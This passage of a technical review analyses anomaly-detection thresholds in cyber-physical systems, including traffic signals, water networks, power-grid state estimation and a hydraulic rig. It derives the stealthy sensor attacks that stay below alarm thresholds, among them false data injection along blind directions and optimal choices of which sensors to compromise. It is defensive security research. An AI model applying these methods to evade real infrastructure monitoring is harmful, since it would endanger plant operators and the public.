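Squared error is only a proxy for the operator's actual loss. In the 2019 grid simulations, forecasts that were too low did more damage than forecasts that were too high, but squared error weights both equally. A more accurate loss function would depend on the decision the controller makes with the data.

### Setting thresholds by the controller's decision

Ghafouri and colleagues built their 2018 traffic-signal design around such a loss. Their approach, which they call application-aware anomaly detection, changes only the thresholds of an existing detector.

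The controller receives a set of readings $w$ and chooses the action $u$ that maximises a utility $J(w, u)$. At a road junction, the action is which directions get a green light. The utility is based on pressure, which is the number of vehicles in a queue minus the number in the queues it leads into. The controller gives a green light to the directions with the most pressure, allowing for how many vehicles each can carry.

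Now let $v$ be the readings that an error-free detector would have passed on, meaning the measurement for each healthy sensor and the prediction for each anomalous one. If detection errors cause the controller to receive $w$ instead, it chooses the action $u(w)$, and the loss is

$$\Delta J = \max_u J(v, u) - J(v, u(w)).$$

An error that doesn't change the traffic lights therefore causes no loss. Ghafouri and colleagues illustrate this with a sensor that reports 30 vehicles waiting to go east. The table shows the loss each error would cause if the only other traffic were one northbound or southbound queue. The last column assumes both errors are equally likely.

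| Predicted eastbound queue | Queue on the crossing road | Loss from a false alarm | Loss from a miss | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 30 − 15 = 15 | 15 − 10 = 5 | No alarm |
| 10 | 25 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 25 − 10 = 15 | Alarm |
| 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 | Either |

The residual is 20 in both of the first two rows, but the better choice differs, so no fixed threshold on the residual can get both right.

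At a junction with several sensors, any combination of the detector's decisions may be wrong. The probability $P$ of a combination is the product of the corresponding rates for the individual sensors, such as the false alarm rate for a sensor that the detector has wrongly flagged. For a set of thresholds $\tau$, Ghafouri and colleagues define the worst-case loss as

$$L(\tau) = \max_{\text{combinations}} P \cdot \Delta J,$$

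and look for the thresholds that make it as small as possible.

Unlike the mean loss in the worked example, this measure counts only the combination of errors that causes the largest loss, weighted by its probability, and does not use an estimate of how often sensors are anomalous. The operator does not have to make that difficult estimate, but this can lead to too many false alarms where attacks are rare. An operator who compared A and B this way would choose A at both attack rates, because misses dominate the loss and $0.10 \times 21$ is less than $0.40 \times 21$.

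With $n$ sensors there are $2^n$ combinations to check. Ghafouri and colleagues prove that finding the worst one is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no algorithm to do it quickly on every input. The proof starts from the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a network with no link between any two of them, which was already known to be NP-hard.

The proof turns each node of the graph into a sensor that reads 1 when the prediction is 0, and sets the threshold so low that the detector flags every sensor. All error rates are one half, so every combination of errors is equally likely and only $\Delta J$ matters. The utility is defined so that false alarms on a group of sensors cause a loss of 1 per sensor if no two of their nodes are linked, and no loss otherwise. The worst combination is then the largest group of unlinked nodes, so a fast method for finding the worst combination would also solve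 the original problem of finding that group.

They therefore use approximate methods. To estimate the worst-case loss, a greedy algorithm first assumes that every decision is correct, then changes one decision at a time to an error. It always chooses the change that raises the loss most, and stops when no change raises it further. The algorithm can miss pairs of errors that are harmless separately but would switch the lights together, because it stops before trying both.

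A second greedy algorithm chooses the thresholds. At any moment, only the set of flagged sensors affects the controller, so the algorithm builds that set one sensor at a time. It starts with no sensor flagged and repeatedly flags whichever sensor reduces the worst-case loss most, until no further flag reduces that loss.

If the thresholds have to stay the same for a longer period, Ghafouri and colleagues use simulated annealing to minimise the average of the worst-case losses over that period. This method repeatedly changes all thresholds by small random amounts and keeps the new values if the loss falls. To avoid getting stuck at a solution that larger changes could improve but small ones cannot, it sometimes also keeps worse values, but less often as the search goes on.

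The approach was tested on a simulated three-by-three grid of junctions. Four main sensors at each junction measured the traffic, one for each direction, and a linear regression made the predictions from eight redundant sensors nearby. Four decisions per junction give only 16 combinations of errors, so a computer could have checked them all despite the hardness result.

The simulation covered four hours in steps of 10 seconds. The researchers trained the regression on the first two hours and used the rest to measure the error rates at each threshold. The regression's mean squared error was 2.14 on the training data and 2.87 on the test data. They then simulated three kinds of sensor fault, each with a probability of 5 per cent. Some sensors counted 3 to 7 per cent too many vehicles, some counted 7 to 13 per cent too few, and some had random noise with a standard deviation between 15 and 35.

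The application-aware thresholds ranged from 1.3 to 26.5, with a mean of 5.6, and gave a false alarm probability of 0.047. The researchers compared this detector with one that used a fixed threshold of 3.9, chosen to give the same false alarm probability. Over two hours, the application-aware detector released more pressure in every 12-minute interval except one, in which the fixed-threshold detector released slightly more.

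Matching the false alarm probability was a good choice, because it means the advantage did not come from raising more or fewer false alarms. But the evidence is thin. The abstract mentions several baseline detectors, but the paper reports results for only this one, and it shows the gain in a graph without giving an average. The comparison also changes two things at once, since the baseline ignored traffic and kept its threshold fixed. Finally, the anomalies were random faults rather than false readings that an attacker had timed to do the most harm.

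### When the damage depends on the hour

An alarm can also take up staff time. *Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (Ghafouri, Abbas and colleagues, 2016) considers a plant where staff must investigate each alarm and an attack does more damage at some hours than at others. A higher threshold means fewer investigations but a longer delay before the detector catches an attack. For a CUSUM test, *OT-DETECT* proves that the number of time steps needed to guarantee detection with a given probability grows linearly with the threshold.

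For a fixed threshold $\tau$, the loss over $T$ time steps is

$$L(\tau) = C \cdot F(\tau) \cdot T + \sum_{k=k_a}^{k_a+\delta(\tau)} D(k).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of a false alarm, $F(\tau)$ the false alarm rate, $\delta(\tau)$ the detection delay and $D(k)$ the damage that an undetected attack does at time $k$. The attacker knows the threshold and starts the attack at the time $k_a$ that maximizes the damage done before detection.

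The example covers one day in a water network, in hourly steps, with damage proportional to water demand. When each false alarm added 8 to the loss, the best fixed threshold had a detection delay of six hours and a total loss of 181.86. Damage from the attack made up 99 of this, and about ten false alarms made up the other 83. When each false alarm added 7, the best threshold was lower, with a delay of five hours.

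Ghafouri and colleagues then allowed the threshold to change during the day, with each change adding 10 to the loss. The best plan almost switched the detector off for the first 11 hours by setting the detection delay to 23 hours. It cut the delay to one hour when demand was high and used three hours for most of the rest of the day. The total loss fell to 138.88. Only 39 of this was damage from the attack, 20 came from the two threshold changes, and the remaining 80 again corresponds to about ten false alarms. Almost the same number of alarms protected the plant much better because more of them came in the hours when an attack would have been most harmful.

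These figures only illustrate the method, because ten false alarms a day would be too many for most control rooms and the relation between delay and false alarms came from an earlier study of a different process. A later version used measurements that a US water utility had taken every ten minutes for six weeks (Ghafouri, Laszka and colleagues, 2019, *A game-theoretic approach for selecting optimal time-dependent thresholds for anomaly detection*). With simulated contamination attacks, varying the threshold over time reduced the calculated loss by 16 per cent, from 222.45 to 187.72, compared with 24 per cent in the first example. In simulations of 42 days, the average loss with varying thresholds was 195.83, about 4 per cent more than calculated.

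### Measuring the damage of undetected attacks

The calculations so far need a miss rate or a detection delay, which engineers usually measure on a fixed set of attacks. Urbina and colleagues argue that such measurements are the wrong ones for an attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold. This attacker always keeps the detection statistic at or below the threshold, and designs a new attack if the operator lowers the threshold. Recall is then zero at every threshold, so the usual ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, is a flat line at zero and can't show which detector is better.

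Urbina and colleagues judge detectors by the damage an undetected attack can do instead of by recall. They plot the largest deviation per unit of time that such an attack can cause in an important quantity, such as the acidity of water, against the expected time between false alarms. If two detectors raise false alarms equally often, the better one is whichever lets an undetected attacker do less damage.

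The average time between false alarms, on the horizontal axis, is easy to measure. The engineer runs the detector on data without attacks and divides the length of the recording by the number of alarms. Urbina and colleagues prefer this measure to a false alarm rate because the meaning of a rate depends on how often the detector decides. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a detector that checks a temperature every hour raises a false alarm about every six weeks, but one that checks 20 camera frames a second raises one every 50 seconds.

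For the vertical axis, the engineer must find the most damaging undetected attack at each threshold. If the model's expected value is $\hat{y}$, an attacker facing a stateless test with threshold $\tau$ can report $\hat{y} + \tau$ at every step. Under a CUSUM test with bias $b$, the attacker can deviate once by $\tau + b$, which brings the sum up to the threshold, and then by only $b$ per step.

With the settings from the Zurich example, the stateless test allows an error of 3 °C in every hour, or 72 degree-hours over a day. The CUSUM test allows 6 °C once and 1 °C in each of the other 23 hours, or 29 degree-hours. These totals assume that the model's expected values are correct and that the false readings do not shift them. CUSUM limits the total error much better, but it allows twice the error in a single hour. If the operator's main danger is a shortage in one evening hour, the stateless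 test may be the safer choice. Urbina and colleagues let the designer put a different measure of harm on the vertical axis, and the electricity operator could use the amount of load shedding.

Their experiments on a water treatment plant show why the measure matters. A linear model with a CUSUM test had 100 per cent recall in their first trials, which included several random attacks. They then designed attacks to stay below the threshold. The attacker needed less than three minutes to push the pH below 5, the level that damages the plant, with the linear model, and more than five minutes with the best nonlinear model. No model they tried could prevent the damage if the attacker had enough time.

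The measure also helped in choosing a threshold for a water tank. The attacker made the tank overflow by reporting a level that rose more slowly than the real one. The controller closes the inlet at a reported 0.8 metres and the tank overflows at 1.1 metres, so the attacker needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the reported and real levels. The stateless test could prevent this only with a threshold so low that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average, which is still eight or nine a day. This estimate is rough because the attack-free recording lasted eight hours and so can have contained only about three false alarms at this setting.

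A safety limit can therefore determine the threshold directly. In *Evaluating the Security of Anomaly Detection in CPS*, Cárdenas and Daescu describe a simulated chemical reactor that becomes unsafe at a pressure of 3,000 kilopascals. With any threshold below 1.8, undetected attacks could not raise the pressure that far.

Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, derive a general limit of this kind for linear systems. Their attacker controls every sensor. If normal disturbances never exceed $d$, the error in the estimated state of the plant stays below

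$$c_1 d + c_2 \tau,$$

where the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the plant and the estimator. Lowering the threshold therefore lowers the bound in a straight line. Stafström and colleagues compare it with the error bound for normal operation, which many controllers already use as a safety margin. If the threshold is just high enough to rule out false alarms, the bound under attack is almost always the larger of the two. An operator who wants the existing margin to cover attacks as well will generally have to accept some false alarms. For a plant that is unstable by itself, no threshold is low enough, because an undetected attacker can make the error grow without limit.

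*A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes switching at random between high and low thresholds to ease the trade-off between detection and prediction loss.

The measure of Urbina and colleagues counts false alarms but not their consequences, although a false alarm that triggers an automatic response can itself do harm. For systems that respond automatically, they suggest measuring the effect of the false response, as the value of 4 after recovery does in the worked example.

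It also leaves out attackers who don't mind being caught. *Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) compares small and large manipulations of a traffic signal. The detector caught the large ones sooner, but they still held up more vehicles before detection, and the total damage rose steadily with the size of the attack. The detection delay limits how much damage such an attacker can do, so the operator needs to know that delay as well as the worst undetected damage.

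### The worked example with an adaptive attacker

In the worked example, the miss rates were fixed at 10 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B. An adaptive attacker, who designs the attack around the defence, uses only manipulations that the detector will miss, so the miss rate is 100 per cent at both settings. If these attacks still caused a squared error of 25 and occurred in 1 per cent of hours, the mean loss would be 1.39 for A, 1.27 for B and 1.24 with no detector, so the operator would do better without one.

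*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes "hidden" attacks, which raise alarms exactly as often as clean data do. Recall then equals the false alarm rate, 5 per cent for A and 1 per cent for B, and the operator cannot detect the attack from the number of alarms.

However, an attacker who has to stay below the threshold usually can't do as much damage as before. Let $e_A$ and $e_B$ be the squared errors from the worst undetected attacks at settings A and B. With attacks on 1 per cent of hours, A is better only if $e_A$ is at least 12 lower than $e_B$. With attacks on 10 per cent, a difference of 1.1 is enough. Tests on recorded attacks can't measure these errors, because they depend on which readings the attacker can change and how much the attacker knows about the detector.

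## Why can a detector that catches random faults miss a chosen manipulation?

The errors $e_A$ and $e_B$ in the worked example are solutions to an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the false data that do the most damage while the detection statistic stays at or below the threshold. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review two decades of work on this problem, which they write in essentially this form:

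$$\max_a \; \mathcal{J}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_D(r) \le \tau.$$

Here $a$ is what the attacker adds to the data, and $\mathcal{J}(a)$ is the damage this causes, which for a guarded predictor is the prediction loss. The residuals under attack are $r$, and $f_D$ is the rule that turns them into the detection statistic, such as chi-squared or CUSUM.

The attackers in the 2019 load-forecasting studies could change each temperature only up to a fixed limit. Anand and Pappas consider the risk of detection a more realistic constraint. It can also restrict the attacker much less, because some large changes barely affect the detection statistic.

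Anand and colleagues give an example with seven connected water tanks. The detector uses the measured level of tank 1, but the damage is the deviation in the level of tank 6. The attacker falsifies the command to the inlet, not a reading. Only a tenth of the falsified inflow goes to tank 1, and the rest goes to tank 2, which feeds tank 6. In the simulation, the detection statistic stayed below the threshold while the level in tank 6 deviated considerably.

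### An example with two sensors

Suppose an operator receives temperatures $x_1$ and $x_2$ for two neighbouring towns that normally have the same weather. The detector raises an alarm when $|x_1 - x_2|$ exceeds 0.5 °C. The predictor uses the average, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Before the attack, the two temperatures are equal.

An attacker who controls both values can add 5 °C to each. The average rises by 5 °C, but the difference stays at zero. Adding 20 °C would also evade this detector, although a simple check for impossible temperatures might catch it.

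An attacker who controls only $x_1$ is much more restricted. Adding $d$ to $x_1$ changes the difference by $d$ and the average by $d/2$, so if the towns start at the same temperature, the average can move by at most 0.25 °C without an alarm. If $x_1$ starts 0.2 °C higher, the attacker can add at most 0.3 °C but can subtract up to 0.7 °C, which moves the average up by 0.15 °C or down by 0.35 °C.

If the predictor's output depends on $x_1 - x_2$ instead, an attacker who controls both values can still move this difference by only 0.5 °C, because the detector checks exactly that difference.

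A blind direction is a combination of changes that leaves the residuals unchanged. In this example, it is an equal shift in both temperatures, which badly harms a predictor that uses their average but doesn't affect one that uses their difference. A blind direction therefore matters only if the predictor responds to it.

Tests with random faults can easily miss this weakness. If both sensors have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 °C, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 7 °C. The detector then flags roughly 94 per cent of the faults, because two independent errors are rarely within half a degree of each other. An attacker can reduce recall to zero by making the two errors equal every time.

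To move the readings in a direction the detector is blind to, an attacker usually has to change several of them together. Anand and colleagues give the example of an electric motor, where each speed has a known maximum torque, so an attacker who falsifies the speed may also have to falsify the torque.

### False data in power grids

The idea comes from research on power grids. A control centre needs to know the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angles at its nodes, and estimates it from meters that measure power. In the usual linear approximation, the $m$ meter readings $z$ depend on the $n$ state variables $x$ by

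$$z = Hx + e,$$

where $e$ is measurement error and the matrix $H$ follows from the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The control centre computes the estimate that fits the readings best,

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z,$$

with a diagonal matrix $W$ that gives accurate meters more weight. There are more meters than state variables, so the readings can contradict each other. The control centre assumes that some measurements are bad if $\lVert z - H\hat{x} \rVert$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Bi and Zhang (2016), in *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid*, point out that this test treats errors as random and unstructured.

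Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how an attacker can get past it. The attacker picks any error $c$ to introduce into the estimated state and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. If we put $z + Hc$ into the formula for the estimate, the result is $\hat{x} + c$. The new residual is

$$z + a - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} + (a - Hc) = z - H\hat{x},$$

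the same as before the attack. If the original readings passed the test, the false ones pass it too. The vectors that can be written as $Hc$ form the column space of $H$, and they are the blind directions of this detector. In physical terms, the attacker reports what the meters would have shown if the grid had been in the state $x + c$. Those readings are consistent with each other, and the test checks only consistency.

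The two-town example is a small case of this. If both sensors measure one unknown temperature, $H$ is a column of two ones. With equal weights, the best estimate is the average of the two readings, the residual depends only on their difference, and the column space consists of equal shifts to both.

The largest grid that Liu and colleagues simulated has 300 nodes, 1,122 meters and 299 state variables, so the column space of $H$ covers 299 of the 1,122 dimensions in which measurements can vary. If all meters have equal weight and random errors of the same typical size, on average 73 per cent of the squared error lies outside the column space, where it affects the residual. A large random error will therefore almost always cause an alarm, which is why the test had seemed reliable. But errors within the column space do not affect the residual, and an attacker who knows $H$ can compute them.

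The threshold does not limit the size of such an attack. In some simulations, Liu and colleagues used false values 100 times larger than the true estimates. The attacker also does not need many meters. Four of the 1,122 were enough to introduce some error, because a meter's reading depends only on nearby parts of the grid. Most entries of $H$ are therefore zero, and one of its columns has only four non-zero entries.

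The attacker must know $H$ and control the right meters. In a longer version of the paper with the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) are more cautious about how practical the attack is. Maintenance and equipment failures often change a grid's layout, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. Experienced staff might notice something wrong, and the linear approximation becomes less accurate in large grids, which could weaken the attack.

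The longer paper also covers attackers who cannot produce an exact $Hc$. Their false data change the residual by $a - Hc$, but the detector's threshold has to allow for some measurement error, so they can still introduce an error into the estimate if they keep the total residual within the threshold. The attacker who controls only $x_1$ does this to move the average by 0.25 °C.

One defence is to protect some of the meters. Bi and Zhang cite a proof that any injection becomes detectable if the operator secures a "basic measurement set", meaning $n$ meters from which the whole state can be calculated. If the attacker cannot change those readings, no non-zero $c$ is consistent with them. One secure sensor is enough in the two-town example, but the 300-node grid would need 299, which is expensive. "Detectable" means only that the attack changes the residual, so a small enough attack can stay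 below the threshold.

### The visibility margin

The 2009 result covers attacks that leave the residual unchanged, and it treats every error in the estimated state as harmful. A learned predictor may ignore some errors and react strongly to others. In *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (October 2026), Chebolu, Panghal and colleagues propose a "task-conditioned visibility margin" that accounts for both the detector and the predictor. It is the smallest change in the residuals that an attacker must cause per unit of change in the prediction.

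Let $M$ be the set of data sources that the attacker controls and $b$ the list of changes to them. The matrix $J_M$ contains the rates at which the residuals respond to small changes, and the vector $u_M$ contains the rates at which the prediction responds. With $\Omega$ as the covariance of the residuals in normal operation, the margin is

$$\Gamma_M = \min_b \sqrt{b^\top A_M b} \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_M^\top b = 1, \qquad A_M = J_M^\top \Omega^{-1} J_M.$$

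The expression under the root is the chi-squared statistic from earlier, applied to the change in the residuals. With a margin of 2, the attacker therefore has to move the residuals by two standard deviations of their normal noise to move the prediction by one unit.

If some blind direction moves the prediction, the margin is zero. In every other case it has the closed form

$$\Gamma_M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{u_M^\top A_M^{\dagger} u_M}},$$

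where $A_M^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an inverse outside the blind directions. The proof is short. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, every $b$ that satisfies the constraint has

$$1 = u_M^\top b \le \sqrt{u_M^\top A_M^{\dagger} u_M}\,\sqrt{b^\top A_M b},$$

so the second root cannot be smaller than the closed form. The change

$$b^* = \Delta\, \frac{A_M^{\dagger} u_M}{u_M^\top A_M^{\dagger} u_M}$$

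reaches this minimum and moves the prediction by $\Delta$. It is the least visible attack of its size.

The table applies the formula to the two towns, with the noise variance $\Omega$ set to 1. The last column is the threshold, 0.5, divided by the margin.

| Attacker controls | Predictor uses | $J_M$ | $u_M$ | Margin | Largest undetected change in the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Average | $(1, -1)$ | $(½, ½)$ | 0 | No limit |
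| $x_1$ only | Average | $1$ | $½$ | 2 | 0.25 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Difference | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, -1)$ | 1 | 0.5 |

The margin matters for the choice between settings A and B. If it is positive, halving the threshold roughly halves the largest undetected change in the forecast. If it is zero, $e_A$ and $e_B$ are equal, and a lower threshold causes more false alarms without reducing the damage such an attacker can do.

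The margin cannot rise when the attacker gains control of more sources, and Chebolu and colleagues prove that adding an independent check never lowers it. The margin does not depend on the units of the attacker's changes, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, but it does depend on the units of the prediction, which makes it harder to compare across tasks.

Anand and colleagues describe a related measure from control engineering for attacks that develop over time. This measure, the output-to-output gain, is the most damage an attacker can do over a whole attack while the sum of the squared residuals stays below a limit. For a linear system without memory, with damage squared and the limit set to 1, the gain equals $1/\Gamma_M^2$. In systems with memory, the gain can show a weakness that a one-step calculation would miss. In some plants, the effects of certain growing inputs on the residual cancel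 at every step while the damage grows, so the gain is infinite.

### What a local measure leaves out

The visibility margin is a local measure. Real detectors and predictors are usually nonlinear, so $J_M$ and $u_M$ describe their behaviour only near the current data. Chebolu and colleagues prove that the least possible change in the residuals for a prediction change of $\Delta$ is

$$V_M(\Delta) = \Delta\,\Gamma_M + O(\Delta^2),$$

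provided that the attacker's changes shrink in proportion to $\Delta$. The correction term is negligible for small attacks but may dominate for large ones.

They call a detector "first-order blind" when the margin is zero. An attacker can then often move the prediction further without being noticed. If the rank of $J_M$, roughly the number of independent directions the detector responds to, is constant near the current data, there is a curved path along which the prediction changes but the detector's output stays exactly the same. To follow it, the attacker has to adjust the mix of changes along the way.

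Without this condition, a zero margin can be misleading. Suppose a residual equals $b^2$, where $b$ is the only value the attacker can change. The residual's slope at $b = 0$ is zero, so the detector is first-order blind there. But changing $b$ from 0 to 1 raises the residual from 0 to 1, which the detector may well catch.

### Results on a hydraulic test rig

Chebolu and colleagues ran their main tests on data from a laboratory hydraulic rig with a working circuit and a cooling and filtration circuit. The dataset, *Condition monitoring of hydraulic systems* (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 2018), contains 2,205 load cycles of 60 seconds each. Its 17 channels include pressures, flows, temperatures, vibration, motor power and "virtual" measurements such as cooling power. While the rig ran, the experimenters varied the condition of the cooler, a valve, the pump and the hydraulic accumulator,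 which stores fluid under pressure. The pump, for example, had no, weak or severe leakage. A predictor can estimate these conditions from the channels.

The models received summaries of each channel over a cycle, such as its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. An attacker who could change each summary separately might produce a combination that no signal could have, such as a mean above the maximum. Chebolu and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only the underlying signal, by multiplying it by a factor and adding a constant:

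$$y'_{jt} = (1 + a_j)\,y_{jt} + s_j \beta_j.$$

Here $y_{jt}$ is the reading of channel $j$ at time $t$, $a_j$ is the change in gain, $\beta_j$ is the added bias, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of the channel's cycle mean in the training data. A bias shifts the mean, minimum and maximum by the same amount and does not change the standard deviation. A change in gain affects all four. The margin uses the slope of these relations at zero, but the tests of actual attacks used the exact formulas.

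The detector flagged 82.8 per cent of random corruptions of a single channel. Chebolu and colleagues then checked pairs of a prediction task and a subset of one to four channels under the attacker's control. However, the detector was first-order blind in 64.7 per cent of these pairs.

These percentages describe very different attackers. An attacker with four channels can choose eight numbers, a gain and a bias for each channel, which gives many more ways to make their effects cancel than a random fault in one channel does. Of all possible subsets of one to four channels, 74 per cent have four, so the overall figure from an audit of every subset would mostly describe the strongest attacker. The 64.7 per cent shows that a good score on random faults is weak evidence of how the detector will do against chosen ones, but it does not mean that two thirds of actual attacks would succeed.

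Chebolu and colleagues also tested whether an attacker benefits from targeting the predictor, by comparing manipulations chosen for a particular task with generic stealthy ones. The task-specific manipulations caused more than twice as many falsely reassuring errors. In four of five splits of the data, they also evaded the alarm more often, mainly when the attacker could make only small changes, which is where one would expect a local calculation to work best.

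The attacker needs both $J_M$ and $u_M$ to calculate the least visible attack, and so must know the detector and the predictor. An attacker who doesn't know these models would have to estimate $J_M$ and $u_M$ from substitutes, much as in the learn-and-attack method used against load forecasters.

### Using the margin to decide what to test

A defender can use the margin to decide which combinations of sources to test first. Each margin takes about 85 microseconds to calculate. The 17 channels have 3,213 subsets of one to four channels, so calculating the margin for every subset would take about a second, even with four prediction tasks. Testing actual attacks on every combination would take much longer.

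Chebolu and colleagues ranked held-out subsets and tested the top ten. Ranking by the margin produced a median of four confirmed failures in ten tests, compared with two when ranking by the detector's alarms and none in random order. Other estimates of the residual covariance $\Omega$ gave the same medians, which suggests that the result does not depend on an exact estimate.

However, the simpler task-gradient ranking did about as well. It measures only how strongly the predictor responds to the sources in a subset and ignores the detector. Most of the useful information on this benchmark therefore seems to have come from the predictor, possibly because the detector had so many blind spots that knowing them did little to separate good targets from bad ones. The full margin may be more useful with a detector that has fewer blind spots. Unlike the simpler ranking, it also shows the operator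 the least visible attack, which is a clue to what check is missing.

The margin poorly predicts how much damage an attack will do. When Chebolu and colleagues pooled results across operating states and attacks, the rank correlation between margin and harm was only −0.075; it would be close to −1 if a small margin reliably meant large harm. They therefore recommend using the margin to decide what to test within one audit, and warn against reading it as a probability of failure.

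Some more complex detectors also have this weakness. Chebolu and colleagues applied the margin to GDN, which uses a graph neural network, and TranAD, which uses a transformer, and it ranked vulnerable configurations of both. The usual evaluations of these detectors measure how well they find ordinary anomalies and, as with the hydraulic detector, would not reveal such configurations. All the attacks were offline manipulations of recorded data, and the study did not cover limits imposed by the physical process or attackers whose access to sources changes over time.

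### Removing blind spots with added checks

The last test used a five-source data panel for predicting crop yields in Indian districts. In a linear version of this system, the detector was blind for six combinations of sources. Chebolu and colleagues suggest that operators could also use the margin to decide where to add checks.

The two towns show how an added check can remove a blind spot. Suppose the attacker controls both temperatures and the predictor uses their average, so the margin is zero. The operator installs a separate thermometer in the first town, out of the attacker's reach, and also checks $x_1$ against it. If this check is as noisy as the existing one, then

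$$J_M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Gamma_M = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1.25}} \approx 0.89.$$

An equal shift in both temperatures now shows up in the second check. If the operator keeps the threshold at 0.5 and applies it to the square root of the sum of the two squared residuals, the attacker can move the average by at most 0.56 °C. The best attack raises $x_1$ by 0.45 °C and $x_2$ by 0.67 °C, which splits the discrepancy between the two checks.

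Securing the first town's sensor would protect the predictor better than adding the extra thermometer. The attacker could then change only $x_2$, the margin would be 2, and the limit would again be 0.25 °C. With the extra thermometer, the attacker can still change $x_1$ a little, because the new check has to tolerate some noise too.

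## How much can an attacker who knows a regression-based detector distort a reading?

The visibility margin holds only for small changes and assumes a fixed set of compromised sensors. Ghafouri and colleagues calculated how much an attacker can distort a reading without these restrictions, using the reactor safeguard, in which a regression model predicts each monitored sensor from others. Their attacker knows every model and threshold and can choose which sensors to take over, up to a limited number. The attacker tries to push one critical reading, such as reactor pressure, as low as possible without triggering an alarm, so that the controller raises the real pressure.

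### The attacker's problem

Let $y$ be the true readings, $\tilde{y}$ the readings the system receives and $c$ the critical sensor. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \tilde{y}_c$$

subject to

$$|\tilde{y}_s - f_s(\tilde{y}_{-s})| \le \tau_s \;\text{ for every sensor } s \text{ with a detector},$$

$$|\tilde{y}_s - y_s| \le \eta_s \;\text{ for every sensor } s,$$

$$\lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert_0 \le B.$$

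The thresholds $\tau_s$ limit the residuals. The limits $\eta_s$ restrict the change to any single sensor, for instance because a separate check would catch an impossible value. $\lVert \tilde{y} - y \rVert_0$ is the number of sensors whose readings differ from the truth, and the attacker can alter at most $B$ sensors. If a plant has several critical sensors, the attacker solves the problem for each and picks the one with the best result.

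The model for the critical sensor takes the false readings of the other sensors as inputs, so the attacker can lower the expected value along with the reading. If the true reading equals its expected value before the attack, and $\eta_c$ is large enough not to matter, the largest undetected distortion is

$$y_c - \tilde{y}_c = \tau_c + \big[f_c(y_{-c}) - f_c(\tilde{y}_{-c})\big],$$

which is the threshold plus the fall in the expected value.

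### An example with three sensors

Suppose three sensors all read 10. The detector predicts sensor 1 as the mean of the other two and has a threshold of 1. An attacker who alters only sensor 1 can lower its reading to 9 without detection. If the attacker can also lower sensor 2 by up to 4, reducing it to 6 brings the prediction for sensor 1 down to 8, and the attacker can then lower sensor 1 to 7.

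Now the operator checks sensor 2 in the same way, as the mean of sensors 1 and 3. The previous attack fails, because with sensor 1 at 7 the expected value of sensor 2 is 8.5, and its reading of 6 is 2.5 too low. To stay undetected, the two false readings must satisfy

$$\tilde{y}_1 \ge \frac{\tilde{y}_2 + 10}{2} - 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tilde{y}_2 \ge \frac{\tilde{y}_1 + 10}{2} - 1.$$

Together these give $\tilde{y}_1 \ge 8$, and the attacker gets there by setting both sensors to 8.

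| Sensors with a detector | Sensors the attacker alters | Lowest reading of sensor 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 7 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 8.67 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 8.67 |

The check on sensor 2 raises the lowest reading an attacker can produce on sensor 1 from 7 to 8, and keeps it at 8 however far the attacker could move sensor 2. Without the check, only the limit of 4 on changes to sensor 2 restricts the attacker, and one who could lower sensor 2 by 20 would get sensor 1 down to −1.

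But cross-checks can't stop the attack. Each detector has to tolerate a residual of 1, and each false reading makes the other look more normal, so the attacker can achieve a distortion of twice the threshold. Even with detectors on all three sensors, an attacker who alters only sensor 1 can bring its reading to 9. An attacker who controls all three sensors can lower their readings together, which is a blind direction, so only the limits $\eta_s$ constrain the attack.

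The fourth row of the table shows why the choice of sensors matters. Altering sensor 3 instead of sensor 2 can raise an alarm, even though sensor 3 has no detector. Sensor 2 still reports its true value of 10 while both its neighbours' readings have fallen, so sensor 2's detector raises an alarm if they fall too far.

### Computing the best attack

The hard part for the attacker is choosing which sensors to attack, because a plant with 41 sensors has more than a billion possible sets of ten. Once the set is chosen, and if the models are linear, the rest of the problem is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

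Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard. As in their proof for traffic signals, they start from the problem of finding $k$ nodes in a network, no two of which are linked, and turn each node into a sensor. Here they also add one critical sensor. All true readings and thresholds are zero, and the attacker can alter $k+1$ sensors. The detectors use an artificial rule that sets the expected value of an altered sensor to the number of altered sensors if no two of them are linked, and to zero otherwise. The attacker can then raise the critical sensor's reading to $k+1$ only if the network contains $k$ such nodes.

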